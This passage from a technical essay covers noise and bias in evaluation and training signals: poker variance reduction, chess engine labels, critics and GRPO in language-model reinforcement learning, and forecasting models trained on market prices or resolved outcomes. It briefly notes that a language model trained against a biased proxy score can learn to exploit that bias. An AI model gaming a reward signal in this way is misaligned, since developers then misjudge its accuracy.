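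Corrections for decisions also need the exact strategy of at least one player. Human players can't provide theirs, so in practice one player must be a program that can report the probabilities behind its choices. Otherwise, the evaluator can correct only for the cards. For example, Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's strategy, and an established card-only method reduced the standard error of its win rate only from 8.8 to 8.5. The developers, who had the strategy, reached 2.5.

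Finally, whoever chooses the value function must do so before seeing the hands it will correct. Burch and colleagues wanted an unbiased measure so that players could not improve their scores by playing to suit it. AIVAT prevents this because its corrections average zero however someone plays. But an evaluator who chooses the value function after seeing the hands can still bias the result, deliberately or by accident.

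### Tuning the value function on the graded hands

Suppose the evaluator in the card example chooses the estimates after learning that a heart came. If the evaluator sets the estimate for a heart to −200 and the other estimate to 0, the average estimate is −40 and the correction is −40 + 200 = 160, which raises the program's win from 100 chips to 260. Other choices would turn the win into a loss. The proof holds the value function fixed while averaging over all the cards that might have come, so it doesn't apply to a value function chosen to suit the card that did come.

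Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for each situation that arose, or could have arisen, in those hands. They then used gradient descent to change these numbers in small steps toward a chosen goal.

One experiment aimed for the lowest possible variance. After 250 steps, Pluribus and all 13 professionals appeared to win between 200 and 207 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of 2.5 to 11.3. Professionals consider a rate of 10 immense. The result is also impossible, because players can only win chips that other players lose.

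In the other experiment, Kim and Sandholm tuned the value function toward a desired verdict. A ten-step run could "prove" that any given player had won, and another ten-step run on the same hands could "prove" that the player had lost. For Pluribus, the two results were 93 standard errors above zero and 95 below. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that broke the rule, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct. Their experiment used an extreme number of adjustable values, but an evaluator who tried a few plausible value functions and reported the most favorable result would produce a smaller bias that nobody would notice from the results.

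Fixing the value function before the match prevents this, but it stops the model from learning about the players. Li and colleagues show that it is enough to fix the value function before each hand, so it can depend on all earlier hands. In simulated Leduc matches, the standard deviation was 3.97 chips without corrections and 1.80 with a fixed value function based on wrong assumptions about the opponent. Learning from past hands lowered it to 1.49, close to the 1.40 achieved with a value function based on the opponent's actual strategy.

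Evaluators can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 evaluations in which the true win rate was zero. In each one, the evaluator checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th, and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. The evaluator wrongly found a nonzero win rate 61% of the time, even though the corrections were sound.

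Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed to stay valid however often someone checks it. With one version, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a precision of one big blind per hand. That precision is coarse, since a sizable professional edge is only a twentieth of a big blind per hand. This version is also only approximately valid, and its false-positive rate in the simulation was 10.4% instead of the intended 5%. A stricter version produced no false positives, but it requires a firm limit on how large a corrected result can be. Li and colleagues could establish that limit for Leduc but not for no-limit hold'em.

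### Giving uncertain hands less weight

A value function's estimates may be more uncertain for rare situations than for common ones. To reduce the noise further, Kim and Sandholm used models that estimate this uncertainty, calculated the variance it added to each hand's corrected result, and weighted each hand by the inverse of that variance. With their main model, the standard error of Pluribus's win rate fell from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, equivalent to needing 43.0% fewer hands for the same precision.

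This figure looks better than it should because the starting point was poor. The value function had learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, and without the weights its corrections made the result noisier than counting chips, which had a standard error of 8.8. The weighted method needs about 27% fewer hands than counting chips.

Weighting can also bring back bias. For example, if the value function's estimates are less certain for large pots, the method gives those pots less weight, and a player who wins many small pots but loses the large ones will look too good. The bias is approximately Cov(w, v̂)/E[w], where w is now a hand's weight and v̂ its corrected result. Kim and Sandholm argue that their models avoid this because the uncertainty they output depends only on the situation, not on the value they predict. However, the situation includes pot size and card strength, which also affect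 the results.

The paper's own estimates suggest that the problem can be serious. The estimated bias was only 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands for the main model but 8.0 for two simpler ones. For those two, weighting lowered the standard error from 8.3 to 7.4 but moved the win rate from −8.0 to about zero. If the bias estimate is right, weighting raised their typical total error from 8.3 to √(7.4² + 8.0²), or about 10.9, so the unweighted average was the better measure.

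## Game engines: mixing estimated values with final results

Nobody can calculate the odds of winning from a typical chess position the way poker evaluators can calculate the odds of every card, so a chess program has to learn them from examples. Its evaluator is usually a neural network that estimates the expected result of the game from a position. To train it, developers can label each example position with the final result of the game it came from, or with the evaluation of an engine, a program that searches through possible moves.

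DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the final results of games it played against itself. Each position received the label z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained the network to minimize (z − v)², where v is its estimate. The mean of z minimizes the average squared error, so with enough games v approaches the expected outcome. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

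A game's final result is a noisy label for the positions in it. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the player to move wins 40% of games from some position, draws 40% and loses 20%. The expected result is 0.2, but a single result has a variance of 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of 0.75. All the positions in a game share one result, so a long game does not supply many independent labels. The average result is also an unbiased estimate only for the kind of play that produced it. If the players in the training games often spoiled winning endgames, the labels will undervalue those endgames for a stronger player.

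An engine's evaluation, q, is much steadier, but if the engine overrates attacking positions, so will every label it produces. Developers can mix the two:

label = (1 − w)z + wq,

where w is the weight on the evaluation. If q is too high by b, a network trained on unlimited games learns μ + wb. With n independent games through similar positions, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²b², which is lowest when

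w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²).

For the position above and an engine error of 0.1, the best weight on the evaluation is 0.98 with one game, 0.50 with 56 games and 0.05 with 1,000. These figures assume that the engine's error is the same in all these positions. Because the best weight changes with the number of games, no single weight suits every training run.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's approach, considered training the network on q, the average of its own estimates over the many possible continuations examined in a search. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) argued that a network searching 800 positions is stronger than the same network looking at one, so it can act as a teacher. An experiment with a separate, larger teacher supported the general idea. When a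 small network learned from the teacher's outputs, its error in predicting moves fell from 1.591 to 1.546, almost halfway to the teacher's own 1.496.

A network's own search can pick up the network's errors, which a fixed teacher cannot do. Following a finding by developers at Oracle, Cyanogenoid recommended averaging q, the search's value estimate, with z, the game's final result. This would prevent errors in q from reinforcing themselves until its values became nonsensical, and would limit the damage when a search stops just before a decisive event.

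A simple model shows how the real results help. Suppose the network overrates a position by b, its search multiplies the error by k, and the training target gives the search's estimate weight w. The next network's error is then wkb. With w = 1, the error persists if k = 1 and grows if k is larger, which can happen because search tends to select moves the network overrates. With w = 0.5, the error halves each round if k = 1 and shrinks for any k below 2. Cyanogenoid reported no match results for the mixture, so the case for equal weights depends on this kind of reasoning and on Oracle's finding.

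Leela Chess Zero also tried a more informative label. Its *whats going on with training* (2019) describes a test network that learned the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. These probabilities distinguish a guaranteed draw from a position with equal chances of winning and losing and no chance of a draw. Both have an expected result of 0, but the variance of the final result z is 0 for the guaranteed draw and 1 for the other position.

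The trainer for Stockfish's neural network has a setting called lambda, which controls the weight on search scores. At 0, the network learns only from game results, and at 1 only from search scores. In a forum thread, *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation* (2023), an engine developer wrote that, as far as they understood, Stockfish was using 1.0 at the time. This account is second-hand, but *TL;DR*, a post on the same forum, describes a mixture as the usual practice in chess.

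Real results still matter when the labels are all evaluations. Stockfish's trainer documentation describes a script that makes saved networks play games and ranks them by the results. This ranking can expose a game-losing error that a network has copied from the evaluations, whereas comparing the network with those evaluations would count the error as correct.

Matches between engines are weaker evidence of which labels are best. In the season 26 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela by 31 wins to 17, with 52 draws. Leela Chess Zero's page on the match lists the gap as 49 rating points, with an error of 49. The engines also differ in their networks and search methods, so even a much longer match would not isolate the effect of the labels.

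### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a more general way to combine estimates and results. It moves the estimate for one state toward the estimate for a later state, without waiting for the end. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s, r the reward after a step, and γ a discount on later rewards. The temporal-difference error is

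δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If a chess evaluator rates a position at 0.2 and the next one at 0.5, the error is 0.3 (with no discount), and training raises the earlier estimate.

The target can also include the rewards from several steps before using an estimate, or it can be the full return, the total reward actually received. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how these targets are mixed. The target with k steps of rewards has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and the full return gets the remaining weight. Setting λ = 0 uses only the next reward and estimate, while λ = 1 uses only the full return, as in AlphaZero. Stockfish's lambda is reversed, so 1 means using only evaluations.

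Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same weighting to the training of policies. Their method estimates an action's advantage, which is how much better its expected outcome is than the policy's average from the same state:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Training then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

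Suppose a language model solves a math problem in three steps, and its correct answer earns a reward of 1. A value model, or critic, had estimated its chance of success at 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.4 after the second. With γ = 1, the three errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

| Step | Estimate before the step | δ | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
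|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0.5, for example, the first step's advantage is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

λ determines whether training discourages or encourages the second step. If the true chance of success after that step was 0.4, the step was a mistake, and training with λ = 1 rewards it only because the model got lucky. If the true chance was 0.8, the step was good, and training with λ = 0 would penalize it every time the model took it.

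### Baseline or target

The value function appears twice in the formula for δ. V(sₜ) is a baseline subtracted from what follows, and V(sₜ₊₁) stands in for rewards that have not yet arrived. Errors in the two terms have different effects.

Suppose a model chooses options A and B with equal probability, and A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. The correct baseline is 0.6, which gives average advantages of 0.2 and −0.2. If the critic wrongly sets the baseline at 0.9, the advantages become −0.1 and −0.5, but the gap between them is still 0.4. Only this gap affects the average update, because the two probabilities must add up to 1, so training still shifts toward A.

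The general proof takes one line. Write π(a) for the probability of action a. A baseline that does not depend on the action contributes a multiple of

Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = ∇Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

to the average policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. A bad baseline can therefore add noise but not bias, like a bad value function in poker.

Suppose training instead uses the critic's estimates of what follows each option, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap becomes −0.1, so training shifts toward B, the worse option, and more samples make that shift more reliable. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ = 1 avoids this error however inaccurate the critic is, while a lower λ avoids it only if the critic is accurate. With a baseline, the real reward still determines the average update, whereas bootstrapping replaces part of that reward with the critic's estimate.

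### Why language-model training dropped the critic

Early training of language models on human feedback mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which needs no critic. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each before the division.

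Dropping the critic saves close to half of a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Critics are also hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token (the last word or part of a word), as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes.

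The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training penalizes a sound first step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it. The baseline is also the average for the whole task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this average becomes a poor match for the agent's situation as a long task goes on.

### What a badly initialized critic does

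Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) showed in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* how a critic can ruin training even when the final reward is reliable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems, using a rule-based verifier that checked only the final answer. They started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. Reward models learn to score complete answers, and this one gave lower scores at earlier points in an answer.

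The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer got longer, even if the reasoning had not improved. Each rise produced a positive δ, and the earliest tokens got the largest advantages because these δs added up. The policy learned to favor early tokens and wrote much shorter answers, although the verifier did not reward or penalize length. The policy's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

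Yuan and colleagues made two changes, which together raised accuracy to 41.9%. First, before training the policy, they froze it, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the real results. Second, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, so a critic trained with that setting learns the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own estimates. They then kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied the policy's setting.

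| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

With a well-prepared critic, some bias was worth accepting for the reduction in noise. Yuan and colleagues also say that any value function can be used in the policy gradient without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline. When λ is below 1, the critic's later estimates remain in the formula and can still add bias.

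*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work and scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47 for GRPO and 50 for DAPO, an improved critic-free method. Its score fell to 11 without critic pretraining and to 33 without separate λ settings. Changes other than the critic also contributed to the lead over GRPO, including extra training on correct answers, which was worth about six points.

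*VAPO* adjusts the policy's λ to the answer's length in tokens, l, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Even so, the weight on the actual result at the first token is only about e⁻²⁰, or two parts in a billion. Updates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates, and real results affect them only by training the critic, which helps explain why the critic's preparation mattered so much.

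### Where critics have returned

Critics have come back mainly for agents, whose attempts can involve dozens of actions and take a lot of computation to repeat. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one attempt per task instead of a group and updates the critic more often than the policy. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on this method, reports that pretraining the critic was essential for it. *SAPO* (2026) avoids a second network by having one model produce both the actions and the value estimates.

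Larger critics may not be more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from a partly written solution. Errors were similar at every size and varied sharply among ten repeats. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more with size. A critic also needs information about the model whose success it is predicting, and even GPT-5 was a poor critic when it had too little.

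In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They split the squared error of a policy gradient into ‖b‖² + V/B, where b is now the gradient's bias, V is its variance for one attempt, and B is the number of attempts per update. As with the average of real outcomes, a larger B reduces the noise but not the bias.

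Wei and colleagues mainly measured whether the gradient points in the right direction. They approximate its expected cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match, as

c/√(1 + ν/B),

where c is the similarity with unlimited attempts and ν measures noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. PPO is more accurate up to about 433 attempts per update, and GRPO beyond that.

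The training runs followed this pattern. On math problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9–2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, but with 2,048 all methods were within 0.6 points of one another. GRPO usually overtook the versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping, but more often only matched those that relied on it lightly.

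In simulated control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did almost as well as one with light bootstrapping, with scores within 0.004 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1 at every batch size. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, saw a sharp drop at λ = 1. Their math answers could run to thousands of tokens, whereas the control tasks had at most 200 actions, so the math answers probably had more noise for bootstrapping to remove.

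These results come from well-prepared critics. In the language-model runs, Wei and colleagues pretrained the critics and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or the tests used for grading. They also trained each terminal agent only once per setting. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched the accuracy of GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computing (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computing.

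## Forecasting: market prices as the truth to be learned

A question such as whether a government will fall by June produces a single yes or no, sometimes months after the forecast, and nobody can rerun the event to get more outcomes. Prediction markets provide a probability estimate much sooner. On sites such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Developers who train language models to forecast can reward a model for matching the current price, or wait and reward it for being right about the event.

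Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, (p − Y)², where p is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is μ, the average score is

(p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term is outcome noise, which no forecaster can avoid, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting μ. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

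### What a price does to the score

If an evaluator replaces the result with a market price m = μ + b, the score becomes (p − m)². Since p − m = (p − μ) − b, expanding the square gives

(p − m)² = (p − μ)² − 2b(p − μ) + b².

The first term is the error the evaluator wants to measure. The last term, b², is the same for every forecaster, so it cannot change a ranking. The middle term favors forecasters who share the price's errors. When the price is too high, b is positive, so a forecaster who is also too high looks better than they are, and one who is too low looks worse. Over many questions, this term averages out to zero if the price's errors have a mean of zero and are unrelated to the forecaster's.

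Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and one forecaster says 0.30 while another says 0.40. The first forecaster's squared error is 0.07 lower if the event doesn't happen and 0.13 higher if it does. The first forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but its standard deviation on a single question is 0.2 × √0.21 = 0.092. It takes about 336 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, found by solving 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√n.

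| Graded against | Score of the 0.30 forecast | Score of the 0.40 forecast | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, 0.30 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.30 |
| Price of 0.34 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | 0.30 |
| Price of 0.36 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 | 0.40 |

On the first question, the ranking flips at a price of 0.35, halfway between the two forecasts. A price of 0.34 therefore ranks them correctly, while 0.36 reverses them. If prices for similar events are always 0.06 too high, grading more questions will not help. With forecasts of 0.30 and 0.32, the ranking would flip at 0.31, so ranking closely matched forecasters requires a very accurate price. Separating those two by outcomes instead would take about 8,400 questions.

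### Scoring against a flawed stand-in

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove that when m stands in for the outcome, the score (p − m)² is proper, meaning that it rewards reporting the true probability, if and only if m is unbiased, meaning that its average equals μ whatever μ is. The stand-in doesn't have to be right on any single question. In the example above, if prices of 0.24 and 0.36 occur equally often, the 0.30 forecast scores 0.0036 on average and the 0.40 forecast scores 0.0136, a difference of 0.01, which is correct. A real outcome is also unbiased, because it averages μ even though it is always 0 or 1.

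They tested the idea on 426 people's forecasts of 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which produced geopolitical forecasts for US intelligence agencies. Their stand-in for real outcomes was the forecasters' average, moved away from 50% because such averages tend to be too cautious. An average of 70%, for example, became 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. They then tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs. With up to four questions, scoring against the stand-in worked slightly better than scoring against real outcomes. With more questions, accuracy rose faster with real outcomes. At 30 questions it was an estimated 82%, compared with 73% for the stand-in, probably because the adjusted average was still somewhat biased.

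Witkowski and colleagues note that a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it, which is perhaps unlikely for a person. A language model can learn to exploit the bias without that knowledge, because training reinforces whatever forecasts score well.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, deal with a stand-in whose errors are known. Theirs is a yes/no signal, such as the verdict of a program that reads the news to decide whether an event happened. Let e₁ be the chance of a no when the event happened, and e₀ the chance of a yes when it didn't. Write S₁ for the score a forecast would get if the event happened and S₀ for its score if not. The surrogate score after a yes is

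[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁),

and after a no it is

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

A forecast of 0.30 has a Brier score of S₁ = 0.49 if the event happens and S₀ = 0.09 if it doesn't. Suppose the signal is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happens. A yes signal then gives a surrogate score of (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09)/0.8 = 0.54, and a no signal gives 0.04. If the event happened, the average surrogate score is 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.49, the same as the Brier score based on the true outcome.

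This correction adds noise. The gap between the two possible scores has grown from 0.40 to 0.50, and with error rates of 30% it would be 1.00. If e₀ + e₁ = 1, the signal carries no information and the formula divides by zero. The correction also requires accurate error rates that do not depend on whose forecast the evaluator is grading. Language-model judges that erred differently on different agents did not meet this second condition.

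Liu and Chen show how to estimate forecasters' error rates without outcomes, using only how often one, two or three randomly chosen forecasters say yes to the same question. The method requires knowing whether more than half of the events happen. It also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed, and that error rates are the same for every event. Copies of one language model reading the same news would violate the independence assumption, and the method would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

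Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) prove in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* that, with those assumptions and enough questions and forecasters, surrogate scores rank forecasters in the same order as real outcomes would. For proxy scores, their proof requires an unbiased stand-in for the outcome that is the same for every forecaster. They also used both kinds of score, and three related ones, to pick the best forecasters in 14 collections of human forecasts. Averaging only those forecasters' answers gave more accurate predictions than standard ways of combining everyone's, and no score was significantly better than the others for this purpose.

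*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such methods and recommends using real outcomes whenever they are available. There is little evidence on how people respond to the alternatives. In one experiment it describes, proxy scoring improved judgments about unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another, people predicted film revenues much more accurately when their scores depended on the true figures instead of the group's median, but they answered different questions under the two schemes.

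### Training a model on prices

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford master's-level thesis, first compared the two kinds of training signal on arithmetic. Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on its squared distance from the correct answer. In another, Levy replaced the correct answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded the model only for using the right format.

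After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% of problems right. Models trained on coin flips got about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and the model trained on the format reward alone got 67.5%. Levy concluded that the noise was usually worse than having no information about the answers. The coin-flip models scored about four standard deviations below the model trained on true answers, but only one below the format-only model. In the first two runs, one coin-flip model finished near the format-only result and the other near the model trained on true answers.

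Levy then trained models on real events, using the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. Each prompt contained the question and a short summary of relevant news written by another AI system. Levy based the reward on cross-entropy, −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), where p is the model's forecast and m is the current market price. This loss is lowest when p = m. Levy trained each model size twice and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training.

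| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

These losses measure distance from Polymarket prices, which also supplied the rewards. The models learned to predict prices on unseen questions better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this does not establish that they predicted the events better. If the prices were consistently biased, learning the bias would have improved the score.

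The larger models did no better than the smallest after training, and Levy suggests that the news summaries limited them all. One summary misreported the state of a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, and the model forecast a 100% chance that it would break by the deadline, when the market price was 0.6%. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because even a forecast that matches a price of 0.50 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. With much longer news summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved considerably more than the small trained models.

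Levy also tried training on resolved questions from two other forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, letting the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in outcomes, but the questions and the sources of information were different too, so the failure is weak evidence against training on outcomes.

In a note dated October 25, 2026, Levy reported that eight of the 1,024 news summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of them belonged to the experiment in the table, and Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. That limit averages the effect over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the lead of 0.2–0.3 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy also regrets not taking the validation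 questions from a later period than the training questions, though in Levy's more recent experience this makes no difference.

The most important caveat is that the training method, GRPO, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which harms calibration when outcomes are random. Levy learned this only later and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

### How GRPO can distort a proper score

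Suppose a model gives two forecasts, 0.20 and 0.30, for an event with a 30% chance. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09, so the lower forecast does better by 0.05. If it happens, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, so the higher forecast does better by 0.15. The lower forecast does better more often, but the higher one, which matches the true chance, does better on average by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

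Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win the same size. With two forecasts, the winner's advantage is always 1 and the loser's is −1. The lower forecast wins 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training now favors it. The same happens when the choice is between 0.10 and 0.20, so the model's forecasts drift toward 0, or toward 1 for events with a chance above 50%. More outcomes cannot correct this, because the error is systematic.

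Using a fixed price as the target avoids the problem, because the forecast nearest the price always gets the best reward, with or without the division. The flaw therefore hurt only one side of Levy's comparison. This includes the arithmetic test, where it would have pushed a correct answer of 30 toward 0. It is unclear how much of the poor result came from this flaw and how much from the coin flips.

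Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw the same drift on real questions. A model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including many at exactly 0% or 100%. A model trained without the division put 7.9% there. That model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the team reduced both faults by adding penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes another forecasting model trained on outcomes with only the group average subtracted.

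### Training on resolved questions

With these changes, outcome-based training worked. Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date, and later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score against the real result. They trained on each question only once, because repeated passes taught the model the answers. The test set had 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

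| Forecaster | Soft-Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, average of seven answers | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading reasoning model when it came out, by a statistically significant margin. Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. Averaging seven answers helped. The best single model trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199. Levy had described these results as weaker than those of larger models and attributed this to noisy outcomes. The 110,000 questions are more than 200 times Levy's 512, which is consistent with the view that outcomes are a usable signal but take far more data than prices.

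*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) used much less data, with 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing. The model also chose its own web searches and sources during training, while filters removed information published after the forecast date. On the test set, it had a soft-Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

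Soft-Brier scores compare forecasts with real outcomes, not with market prices. "Soft" means only that a missing answer scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The result is less impressive than the ranking suggests, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten all the models. The market price scored 0.189. The lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also tiny. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.006, three times the lead.

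Afifi and colleagues made the questions difficult by leaving out any with a price below 10% or above 90%. Training made the model more dependable. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it gave an answer almost every time instead of 79% of the time. It also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8.

Afifi and colleagues hid the price from the models because its effect would have obscured everything else. When they let models look it up, scores fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, and no model reliably beat the market. Losing access to the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055–0.075 points, several times the effect of any training they measured. A comparison between two models could therefore favor either one, depending on which had access to the price.

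### The ceiling at the price

A model graded against market prices can get a perfect score by copying them. Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the price is 0.36. A forecaster who gives the true probability scores (0.30 − 0.36)² = 0.0036, while one who copies the price scores 0, the best possible score. In general, copying makes p − μ equal to b, so the three terms of the decomposition add up to b² − 2b² + b² = 0. A score against prices therefore can never show that a forecaster is more accurate than the market.

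Real outcomes can show this, but only over many questions. The copier's Brier score is worse by 0.0036 on average, and it would take about 930 questions with the same error for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

Errors in market prices limit training less than they limit grading. If some prices are too high and others too low for no systematic reason, a model trained on many of them can average out the errors and become more accurate than a typical price. It will still inherit any bias shared by prices for a whole class of events. If developers grade it against prices, they will count its improvements on individual prices as mistakes.

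The trading test by Turtel and colleagues suggests that such improvements are possible. In a simulation, their trained model bought one share on every test question, choosing yes when its forecast was above the market price and no when it was below, with one cent added for costs. It made $52 on 1,265 bets, even though its forecasts were less accurate than the prices overall. If the bets were independent, luck alone would give the profit a standard deviation of about $14, so a $52 profit would be unlikely by chance. But many Polymarket questions are related, which makes a large profit by chance more likely, and the model's $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. The profit came entirely from forecasts that differed from the price, which training on prices would have discouraged.

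Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, recommend using both market prices and outcomes. In their simulations, prices were the better label when there were few similar events, and outcomes were better when there were many. This is the same tradeoff as in the break-even formula σ²/b². They describe an earlier system that accepted any forecast between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, every forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

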